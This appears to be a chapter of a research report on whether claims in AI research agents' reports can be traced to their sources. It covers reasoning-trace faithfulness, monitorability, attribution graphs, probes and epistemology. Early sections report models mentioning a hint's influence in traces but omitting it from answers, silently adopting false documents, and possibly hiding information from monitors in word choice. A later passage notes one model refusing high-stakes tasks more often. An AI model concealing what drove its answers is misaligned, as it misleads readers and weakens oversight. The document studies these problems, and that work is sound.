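Even when the trace mentions the influence, the final text may not, and most readers see only the final text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared traces with visible answers in 10,506 cases where the same 12 models had chosen the wrong answer that a hint pointed to.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
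| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A reader with only the answers would have found a mention of the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for a reader who also had the traces. The share of cases where only the trace mentioned the hint varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint, although 93% of its traces did.

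Young detected mentions by searching for keywords such as "professor", "pattern" and "source". A trace of several thousand tokens could easily contain the word "source" for some other reason, so the 88% probably overstates how often traces acknowledge an influence. Answers to multiple-choice questions can also be very short, and a model that explains little will leave out the hint along with everything else. The direction of the difference seems more reliable than its size.

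Young suspects that training is responsible, though the study didn't test this. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model may learn to keep the hint in the trace, where it helps with the problem, and drop it from the answer, where it would look suspicious.

### Documents that contradict what the model knows

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model tells the user when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. The researchers, from the company Faculty AI, started with 150 exam questions on health, psychology and economics. They kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without any documents. They then had a language model write documents supporting the wrong answers. Since the models usually got these questions right by themselves, an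 answer that agreed with the false document very probably came from it.

One question concerns a young man with a stab wound to the chest. His doctors should drain fluid from around his heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around his lungs. Each false claim appeared in three formats: a LinkedIn post, an encyclopedia-style article with references and a formal paper. The researchers also varied the stakes, so in this example the user wanted help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's protocol for chest injuries.

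In the first experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions and justified each choice in two to four sentences. The experiment used a smaller sample of the new questions with the article format, plus questions from two older collections. The models usually adopted the document's answer on every set except one, whose false claims were easier to spot. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 did so most often.

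Responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to give the correct answer. Usually the model followed the document without mentioning the conflict, which Luo and colleagues call silent adoption. Gemini and Qwen sometimes flagged the conflict and then followed the document anyway. A reader can catch that kind of mistake because the warning is in the text.

Mentions of the conflict were substantially more common in the trace than in the justification for Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who had only the justification would have missed warnings that were in the trace.

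Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse, with far more warnings in the justification than in the trace. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning, so the "trace" was presumably a summary, which may have left out the conflict. The results for Qwen and DeepSeek are easier to interpret because developers can read those models' full traces.

The second experiment used realistic requests, such as the one about the hospital protocol. Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task but was the most likely to correct the false claim. Luo and colleagues argue that models should become more cautious as the stakes rise, but only Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 completed fewer high-stakes requests than lower-stakes ones. The models flagged conflicts about equally often at both levels.

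The plausibility of the false claim mattered much more. As plausibility increased, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The five models rated plausibility themselves, so a subject expert might have ranked the documents differently. But the pattern is discouraging, because readers need more help spotting plausible false claims than obviously absurd ones.

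The study also measured attribution explicitness, which is whether a reader can tell which claims come from the document and which from the model. An answer passes if it marks the claims it took from the document, even informally, but citations alone don't count. All five models did better on this measure in their final responses than in their traces, perhaps because a model writes the response for a reader and the trace to solve the problem. So a trace can contain a warning that the answer lacks and still show less clearly which claims came from the document.

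Attribution also became less explicit as the document became more formal. A good research agent reads many formal documents, such as journal articles and official reports. However, each prompt in this study contained a single document, and the models didn't search. The models also sometimes flagged a conflict in control documents that were supposed to be accurate, so not every warning was justified.

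### When the model has to write things down

Most hints are easy to use, so a model can switch to A because a professor prefers it without mentioning the professor. The case for traces is stronger when a hint is harder to use. If the hint were that the correct option is the remainder when 347 × 29 is divided by 4, a model that couldn't do this calculation in one step would have to write out the intermediate results and read them back, and the hint would then show up in the trace.

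In August 2025, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind paper that similarly concluded that written reasoning is more faithful when the task requires it.

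These findings are compatible with the hint experiments, and the disagreement is partly about what the trace is for. METR wants to detect AI systems that plan complex harmful actions. Such planning would probably take a lot of written reasoning, and a monitor only has to notice enough of it to raise an alarm. Someone checking a report needs to know which page or premise led to a particular sentence, and a trace that is very useful for detecting harmful plans could be nearly useless for that.

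A trace may add little when the influence is simple, according to a rough measure from Gema and colleagues. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to judge how far each answer was tailored to the user's preference, and scored its judgements on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Access to the trace raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and brought no detectable improvement when the cue was in a tool return. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained about 0.02 in both cases.

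The argument from difficulty also has a gap, because a model may need to write something without the words meaning what they appear to mean. Davies and Bearman describe models that use the text as scaffolding, where writing more tokens gives them room to compute but the words don't reflect the computation. A model could also hide information in its choice of words. Researchers look for scaffolding by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes as expected, and for hidden information by rewording the trace and checking whether performance drops. The hint experiment is designed for a third problem, in which the model settles on an answer early and writes a justification afterwards. It doesn't detect scaffolding or hidden information.

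Models also differ in what they need to write down. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of its previous models. A calculation that one model has to write out may not appear in its successor's trace.

### Which claims a trace can support

A trace is most useful for claims that take several explicit steps. For the mean fall of 4.75 mmHg, it would probably contain the two results, the sizes of the trials and the calculation, all of which a reader can check. It would also show that the model weighted the trials by size, which the sentence in the report leaves out. (If the agent did the calculation in code, the code is better evidence, because someone can run it again.)

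The claim that the tablet prevents about 10% of heart attacks and strokes is harder to check from the trace. The trace may well contain the figure from study C and the arithmetic. But the claim also depends on the fall in blood pressure lasting for years, and a model can assume this without writing it down. So readers can use a trace to confirm the steps it spells out, but they can't assume it lists every premise.

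Opening the source is a quicker and safer way to check a quotation or summary than reading the model's reasoning trace. The trace also doesn't reliably show whether a simple fact came from a page or from the model's training, because the model can recall a fact without writing out any steps.

Extrapolations are often just as easy to make. A model can extend a result to people over 80 by dropping the age range from a sentence, and there may be no step to record. If the trace contains "the oldest participant was 70", a reader knows exactly what to check, which is especially useful if the report omits it. If the trace doesn't mention age, the model may have checked the age range and found no problem, or it may never have checked.

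## What can be read from inside the model

If the model checked the age range, it did so in its internal computation, whether or not the check appears in the trace. Interpretability researchers, who study how models compute their outputs, have recovered steps like this in short, simple cases.

### Why the step is hard to find

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer of the network updates the list. The model uses the final version to calculate how likely each possible next token is. If a model concludes, without writing out any reasoning, that the blood pressure tablet helps people over 80, the step from the trials to the conclusion consists entirely of changes in these numbers.

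A research agent's ordinary logs contain queries, pages and text, but no activations. For a hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per layer, storing them at two bytes each would take about 1.3 megabytes per token. A typical research task, which Google estimates at 310,000 tokens, would take about 400 gigabytes.

A developer could save the exact text in the model's context and recompute the activations later. But the activations are unlabeled numbers, and a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Many parts of the network also affect the next token at once, some raising its probability and others lowering it, so the reason for a word usually can't be found in any one place.

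### How to build an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing some of these contributions as a diagram, called an attribution graph. Each graph explains why the model wrote one particular token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process information within each token position. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive at any moment, and people can often label one by looking at the texts that activate it. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
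2. Adjust this replacement model to the prompt. The researchers add error terms wherever it differs from the original, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output.
4. Prune the graph by removing the features and connections that matter least, then group similar features by hand.
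5. Go back to the original model, suppress or activate some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the third step, one feature's effect on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A feature's total input is the sum of the effects on it. Here is an invented example for a feature that makes the model write "Austin".

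| Source feature | Activation | Weight | Effect | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 55% |
| Say a capital | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Dallas | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

Features also act through other features. If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence by that route is 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44. Adding the direct 0.09 gives a total of 0.53. The pruning uses these totals over all routes to the output to decide what to keep. It typically removes 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.

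The last step is essential, because the replacement model could produce the right word by a different method from the original.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised this answer as a whole, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

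In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model apparently reasoned in two steps and used a memorised shortcut at the same time, so labelling the answer either "inferred" or "remembered" would be only partly right.

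A medical example is closer to what a research agent does. The model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain under the ribs on her right side, and mildly abnormal liver tests. Asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, it suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, and the pregnancy and blood pressure features contributed most to activating them. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. Features for such disorders were already active before that, so the graph showed both the diagnosis the model inferred and the main alternative.

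Other cases were less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model recommended asking about chest pain and sensibly explained that this would help rule out acute heart conditions. But the features for those conditions received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the two candidate diagnoses, although a doctor reading the explanation would probably assume it had.

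### Adding 36 and 59

When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum as near 92. Another group computed the last digit from a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but learn to do arithmetic separately, through whatever calculation training reinforces. If this also applies to research agents, an agent asked how it arrived at a figure may describe a textbook method it didn't use.

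The tests mostly supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such neat patterns.

The same feature for adding 6 and 9 appeared in a list of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume came out in 1960. The model predicted the publication year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model calculated the year, although a date in a reference looks like something a model would copy.

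The method can also provide evidence that a model didn't run a calculation it described. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude used features for the square root of 64 when it worked out the square root of 0.64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it described running a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. This isn't conclusive, because the method misses much of what a model computes.

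### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of the computation. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, so the figure isn't an accuracy rate.

The replacement model is one reason for the failures. Before adding corrections for the prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared a small 18-layer model with its replacement. The two models' most likely next token matched 50% of the time on a sample that left out the easiest predictions. The corrections force the outputs to match but don't ensure that the mechanisms do. When the researchers changed features, the two models responded similarly one layer later, but their responses diverged in later layers.

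The graphs also don't explain attention, which is a bigger problem for research reports. One prompt read "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph showed only that "Sally" had occurred earlier, not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when the model picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how it had recognised the right option. A research agent constantly has to select the relevant figure from a page of figures, so a graph could easily miss the most important step.

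Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added explanations of attention to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (July 2025). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also focuses on why the model attends where it does, and needs no replacement model. Researchers outside Anthropic can check the basic approach on models with public parameters, using the software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by a group that included researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

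### Telling documents from parametric knowledge

The Texas step came from parametric knowledge, because the prompt contained no source for it. When a model writes a research report, a fact is often both in its training data and on a page it has just opened. Two kinds of experiment can help show which source the model used.

One uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They could ask for the capital of Germany after giving the model a document that falsely names Hamburg. If the model answers "Hamburg", it followed the document, and if it answers "Berlin", it presumably relied on its training. After collecting many such cases, the researchers train the probe to predict from the activations which source the model will follow:

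p(document) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w contains one weight per activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the known cases. Researchers then test the probe on questions left out of training.

The known cases all involve a conflict between the page and the model's training. In most sentences of a good report, the two agree, so the answer is "Berlin" either way. The probe will still output a number, but nobody can check whether it is right. The probe may also have learned to detect something else, such as the model's internal response to the unexpected claim that Hamburg is the capital, which would be absent when the sources agree.

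An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by intervening, as they did with Texas. For example, they could weaken the attention components that carry "Hamburg" from the document to the answer and see whether the model switches to "Berlin". Removing the document from the context, as ContextCite does, is a cruder version of the same test, because an intervention inside the model can leave the text unchanged and affect only one route through the network.

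With either method, the result may well be a mixture of page and memory, just as the model reached Austin by two routes.

Models also have internal signals of whether they know something. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Features for a known answer were active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The signal tracked familiarity with the author rather than knowledge of his papers, which is one way a model can come to invent a reference.

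### Tracing a claim to training data

Researchers who establish that a claim came from parametric knowledge may still want to know which training documents it came from. OLMoTrace, a tool from the research institute Ai2, searches for stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data, which is possible because Ai2 publishes the data for its OLMo models. Outsiders can't do the same for the models behind the main commercial research agents, because their developers keep the training data private.

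Suppose a report states that semaglutide imitates a gut hormone, and a search finds the same words in 300 training documents. The match proves that the text was available during training. But the model might have written the same sentence without any of those documents, if it had learned the fact from differently worded pages. It might also have copied the sentence from a page it opened during the research. Or it could have learned the fact from an article in another language, which a search for identical words would miss.

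Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect itself. They ask how the probability of a claim would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. The formula is

influence = −g_c · H⁻¹ · g_d

where g_c shows how small changes in the model's parameters would affect the log-probability of the claim, and g_d shows how they would affect the model's error on the document. H describes the curvature of the average training error, and its inverse translates extra weight on the document into a change in the parameters. A positive result means that the document made the claim more likely.

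A toy model with one parameter shows why the documents that influence an answer can differ from those whose text matches it. Suppose four training documents report that a tablet lowers blood pressure by 6, 6, 6 and 4 mmHg. The model's parameter is its answer, and training sets it to the value with the smallest average squared error, which is the mean, 5.5. A search for "5.5" finds no matching document. If the error is taken as half the squared error, a document's influence on the answer is its figure minus 5.5. That is +0.5 for each of the three documents that report 6, and −1.5 for the one that reports 4, which differs most from the answer and affects it most.

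If we divide the influence by the number of documents and reverse the sign, we predict that removing the 4 would raise the answer to 5.875, but retraining the model without that document gives 6. For a language model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Retraining the whole model to check the result would take far too much computation to do for single claims.

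As with ContextCite, duplicates can hide an effect. If 300 documents contain the same fact, each may have almost no influence alone. A document can also make a false sentence more likely only because the model learned that style of writing from it.

### What a model can put into words

The model that added 36 and 59 couldn't describe its own method, but models can report some of what they represent internally. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which representations models can report. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

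Their tool, the Jacobian lens, looks at the activations in one layer and lists words that the model is disposed to write, either immediately or later. To build it, the researchers measured how small changes in a layer's activations affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The averaging filters out effects that are specific to one context. For activations h, the lens calculates

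word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where J contains the averaged effects, W is the model's own last step from activations to tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into scores that add up to 1. The researchers call the part of the activations that a small number of these word patterns can describe the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

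In one experiment, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model wrote it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

The researchers then split the model's representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately, at equal strength, for the corresponding part of another concept. Swapping the inside part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. Yet the inside part was typically only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore seems to contribute very little to what it reports.

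Some intermediate results pass through the J-space. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying a sentence about an old painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither number appeared in the output. In principle, the lens could also reveal a step that a model left out of a research report.

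Another experiment suggests that a model can use information without having it ready to report. The model read a passage that called for a past-tense verb. When asked to continue the passage, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The model evidently used the tense in both cases. A research agent might likewise take the age of a trial's participants into account without having anything about age in its J-space, unless its task included identifying the age range.

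According to Anthropic's summary, Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked its J-space, but it did badly on more complex reasoning. The lens is therefore more likely to help explain an inference that takes several steps than to show whether a simple fact came from a page.

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the study with one of its researchers while it was in progress, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the tool but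 not on the main findings about Claude.

The lens has limits for tracing claims. It works best for concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Its output is a list of words that doesn't show how they relate. If "seventy" and "elderly" appeared while the model was writing about people over 80, we wouldn't know whether the model was representing the gap in the evidence or only the subject of the sentence.

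### How far this is from labelling a claim

No published study seems to have used any of these methods to label the claims in a long report based on many sources. The closest work labels the steps in reasoning traces. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over each sentence of a trace and used a small network to sort the sentences into groups. A language model then named the groups by what the sentences do, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For one model, 14 of the 15 names matched a label written by a person.

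This shows that activations can be used to classify whole sentences automatically. But a reader who knows that a sentence checks a result still can't tell which source the result came from, or whether the conclusion goes beyond it. The study also used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and tested their reasoning on mathematics problems.

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding one attribution graph took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours per claim, a report with 100 claims would take 200 hours. If Anthropic's success rate of about a quarter held, about 75 of the claims would still have no satisfying explanation. The rate would probably be lower, because a research agent reads far more text than those prompts contained. Automation could reduce the hours, but someone would still have to verify its interpretations.

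Like ContextCite, an attribution graph can't trace a claim beyond the model's context, so tracing a claim that came from a subagent's note would require a second graph for the subagent. Readers can't make either graph for a commercial agent because they don't have its parameters.

Extrapolations may be the hardest claims to trace, because they often arise when the model leaves out relevant information. Standard attribution graphs show only active features. If the model extrapolated a benefit to people over 80 because no features representing the trials' age limit were active, the graph would not show the cause. To find it, a researcher would have to already suspect the age limit and compare the graph with one from a prompt that did activate those features.

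## Whether a checkable argument can replace the actual reasoning

Nobody can yet trace the conclusions in a long report back through the model that wrote it. But if the report contains an argument that readers can check, it may not matter whether the model followed that argument or made it up afterwards.

The case for needing the actual reasoning has three premises:

1. A reader may rely on a claim only if they can tell what it rests on.
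2. The process that produced a claim settles what it rests on.
3. The reader can't see that process or work it out from the report.

If all three premises are true, the reader is not entitled to rely on the claim. The third is largely true of the main commercial research agents, which give readers links and at most a summary of the reasoning. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject one of the other two.

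"Rests on" can refer either to the evidence that supports a claim or to whatever led the model to write it. The first premise is most plausible if it is about evidence, and the second if it is about causes, so the argument doesn't work if the two can differ.

### Finding an idea and justifying it

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) that the argument justifying a conclusion can differ from the thinking that led to it. A mathematician, for example, may find a theorem in one way and present it in another. Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague and often skips steps that a complete account would need. He wanted the theory of knowledge to study a "logical substitute" for it, a series of steps that would justify the conclusion whether or not anyone went through them.

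Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. The most common version of this distinction separates how someone came up with an idea from how strong the support for it is. Reichenbach left discovery to psychology, in a passage quoted in *The Fall of Reichenbach*. His own version of the distinction was complicated, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, and Aufrecht, in *Reichenbach Falls—And Rises?*, doubts that it has a single, easily understood meaning.

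Claude described adding 36 and 59 by a method it hadn't used, but that method still shows that the sum is 95.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses the distinction to defend scientists who work with models they can't interpret. In one of its cases, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property from the geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The mathematicians formulated a conjecture using the three inputs that contributed most to the network's accuracy, revised it after finding counterexamples, and proved the result. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's success had been luck.

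Duede's other case is about predicting where aftershocks will occur. The best theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scientists then found three known physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that the improved theory is justified on its own merits, because it fits known physics and predicts better than the old one.

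This case is less clear than the knot example. A search through many quantities can find a good match by chance, so support for the theory depends partly on how well it predicts earthquakes that were not used in the search.

Duede also accepts that scientists need to see the reasons behind a network's output if they treat it as a finding rather than a hint about where to look. Research reports usually present their claims as findings. His defence therefore applies to a reader who uses a report to find trials worth reading, but not to one who copies its conclusions.

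### Proofs, sums and code

In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) count the computer proof of the four colour theorem as mathematical knowledge, even though nobody can check the whole proof by hand. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved it in 1977 with a computer that spent over a month checking 1,834 cases. Duede and Davey accept the proof because the program did exactly what the mathematicians would have done, only faster, and the mathematicians could in principle have said which case it was checking and how.

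They don't extend this to a neural network that classifies the same cases, even one that has never made a mistake in testing. Its record would be good evidence, like the record of a genius whose explanations nobody can follow, but not a proof.

An opaque model can still write a proof in a formal language, which lets a simple program check that each step follows from the earlier ones. People understand how the checker works, so they don't need to understand how the model found the proof or even be able to read all of it.

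Sometimes a person can do the checking. In one project, a language model wrote programs to build "cap sets", which are sets of points in a particular kind of grid with no three in a line. Other software scored the programs and gave earlier ones back to the model to build on. One program built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians then verified the set.

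A checkable argument can replace the actual reasoning in these cases because a valid deduction stays valid whatever else we learn. If every step follows, it doesn't matter how many attempts failed or whether the model remembered the answer. The same is true of arithmetic, so the size-weighted mean of the two falls in blood pressure is 4.75 mmHg even if the model guessed it.

Code that someone can run again is almost as good. Rerunning it confirms that the program produces the reported result from the data, but doesn't show what else the agent tried. Suppose an agent tests forty relationships, none of them real, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The report might mention only a false alarm and link to a notebook that reproduces it.

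### Five studies out of forty

Literature searches have the same problem. Suppose a report cites five studies that favour a claim. The studies are independent, and each has an 80% chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. A favourable result is twice as likely if the claim is true, so each one doubles the odds that it is. If these five are the only studies, together they multiply the odds by 32, and a reader who started at even odds should now be about 97% sure.

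But suppose the agent found forty studies and cited five because they were favourable. The reader then learns only that at least five of the forty were favourable. This was almost certain whether the claim is true or false, since we would expect 32 favourable studies if it is true and 16 if it is false. The table shows how the value of five citations depends on the number of studies the agent could choose from.

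| Studies found | Chance of at least five favourable if the claim is true | The same chance if it is false | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.010 | × 32 |
| 6 | 0.655 | 0.041 | × 16 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.367 | × 2.7 |
| 20 | Almost 1 | 0.949 | × 1.05 |
| 40 | Almost 1 | 0.99997 | × 1.00003 |

If the five studies were chosen from six, the evidence is half as strong as if there were only five. If they were chosen from forty, a reader who started at even odds should stay at even odds. The report could be identical in every row, so a reader who opened all five links and confirmed every quotation still wouldn't know how many studies the five were chosen from.

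This can happen even if the agent is honest. It might search for "semaglutide cuts hospital costs" and get mostly studies that found savings, or a subagent's notes might leave out the studies that had no clear result.

The agent can leave studies out without doing harm, as long as it doesn't choose which ones by their results. If it had picked five of the forty at random and all five were favourable, they would still multiply the odds by 32.

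Reporting all forty results would also solve the problem, because the same five citations could come from a set that raises the odds of the claim or from one that lowers them. An unfavourable study has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so it divides the odds by three. With 25 favourable studies and 15 unfavourable ones, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.3, but with 24 and 16 they fall to about 0.39 times their original value.

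So the second premise is partly right about inductive claims, because how the agent selected its evidence affects how strongly that evidence supports the claim. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton would have found this less surprising than Reichenbach's followers would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they developed methods meant to both find new knowledge and validate it. The view that an idea's merit doesn't depend on its origin became widely accepted only later.

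But readers only need to know what the agent searched for, what it found and why it left out some of the results. They don't need the model's activations or every thought in its trace. They could do a new search themselves, as the experts who checked Kosmos did, but then they would be relying on their own research instead of the report's. Even a complete search record can't include studies that nobody published.

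### Relying on experts and instruments

A different objection to the first premise is that people often rely on claims without knowing what supports them, and a good track record seems to be enough. Patients trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, and most follow a cardiologist's advice without reading the trials.

Asking the cardiologist for reasons might not reveal the actual reasoning either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. Participants sometimes didn't notice something that had strongly influenced their response, or didn't know it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by judging what could plausibly have caused them. For example, a shopper who picks a jar because it is at eye level might sincerely say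 they chose it for the brand.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and incomplete, and argues that the data don't hold up once one allows for participants responding to what they think an experiment demands. Other critics thought it more productive to study when people can report their reasons than whether they can. But if Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, a rule that requires the actual reasoning would often stop us from relying on human experts too, which makes the rule look too strict.

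However, a track record is only useful for the kind of statement it covers. Kosmos's overall accuracy, for example, makes its interpretations look more reliable than they are.

Building a separate record for each kind of claim takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 5% of its extrapolations wrong, someone would have to check 59 representative extrapolations without finding an error, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Readers would also have to recognise which statements are extrapolations before using the record, so they would still need to know something about what a claim is based on, though not the whole process behind it.

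An agent's record of reliability may also stop applying when its model or search tool changes. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports an experiment in which some kinds of reliability changed with the model and others with the rules and mechanisms around it. Some results contradicted the researchers' predictions. The experiment covered only one agent system.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, raises a more basic doubt about track records. Models that score equally well on test data can behave very differently on new cases, and scientists can't inspect a model's reasoning to predict which will fail. A good average can also hide rare but serious errors. (Durán responds to this second problem by proposing conditions meant to prevent such errors.)

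Duede argues that familiar kinds of trust have a further basis. Scientists trust a simulation because they know the principles of its procedure. A physicist who accepts a mathematician's theorem relies on there being a proof that other mathematicians can evaluate. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

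The report might base its claim that the blood pressure tablet helps people over 80 on a subagent's note, which relies on trials A and B. The researchers who ran those trials have no evidence about people over 80.

Koskinen points out in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that, in the usual account of trust among scientists, we can trust only agents who can take responsibility for what they do. An AI research agent can't, so someone else has to take responsibility for its report.

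### Reasoning or unattributed reuse

A model can also present a good argument that somebody else made. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) contrasts two accounts of how language models produce scientific results, one in which they reason their way to something new and one in which they repeat other people's work without credit. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, because developers keep the training data private and researchers rarely publish the full transcript. Without the transcript, readers can't tell how much of the discovery came from the scientists' own prompts. *Language Models* (2023) compares the problem of hidden training data to an exam in which the student may have memorised the answer key.

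Mossel describes how this can mislead a careful user. The model's output states only that a search didn't find the result, but the user then announces the result as new. Even a perfect proof would show only that the result is true. The evidence that it is new depends on how thorough the search was and whether it would have found the same idea in different words or another language.

For any discovery credited to an AI system, Mossel wants researchers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the full transcript. The major commercial models don't meet this standard. According to Mossel, IBM's Granite models come close, since their data, training procedure and weights are public. Mossel also wants access to every attempt, because failed attempts are less likely to be published and leaving them out can make AI look more useful than it is.

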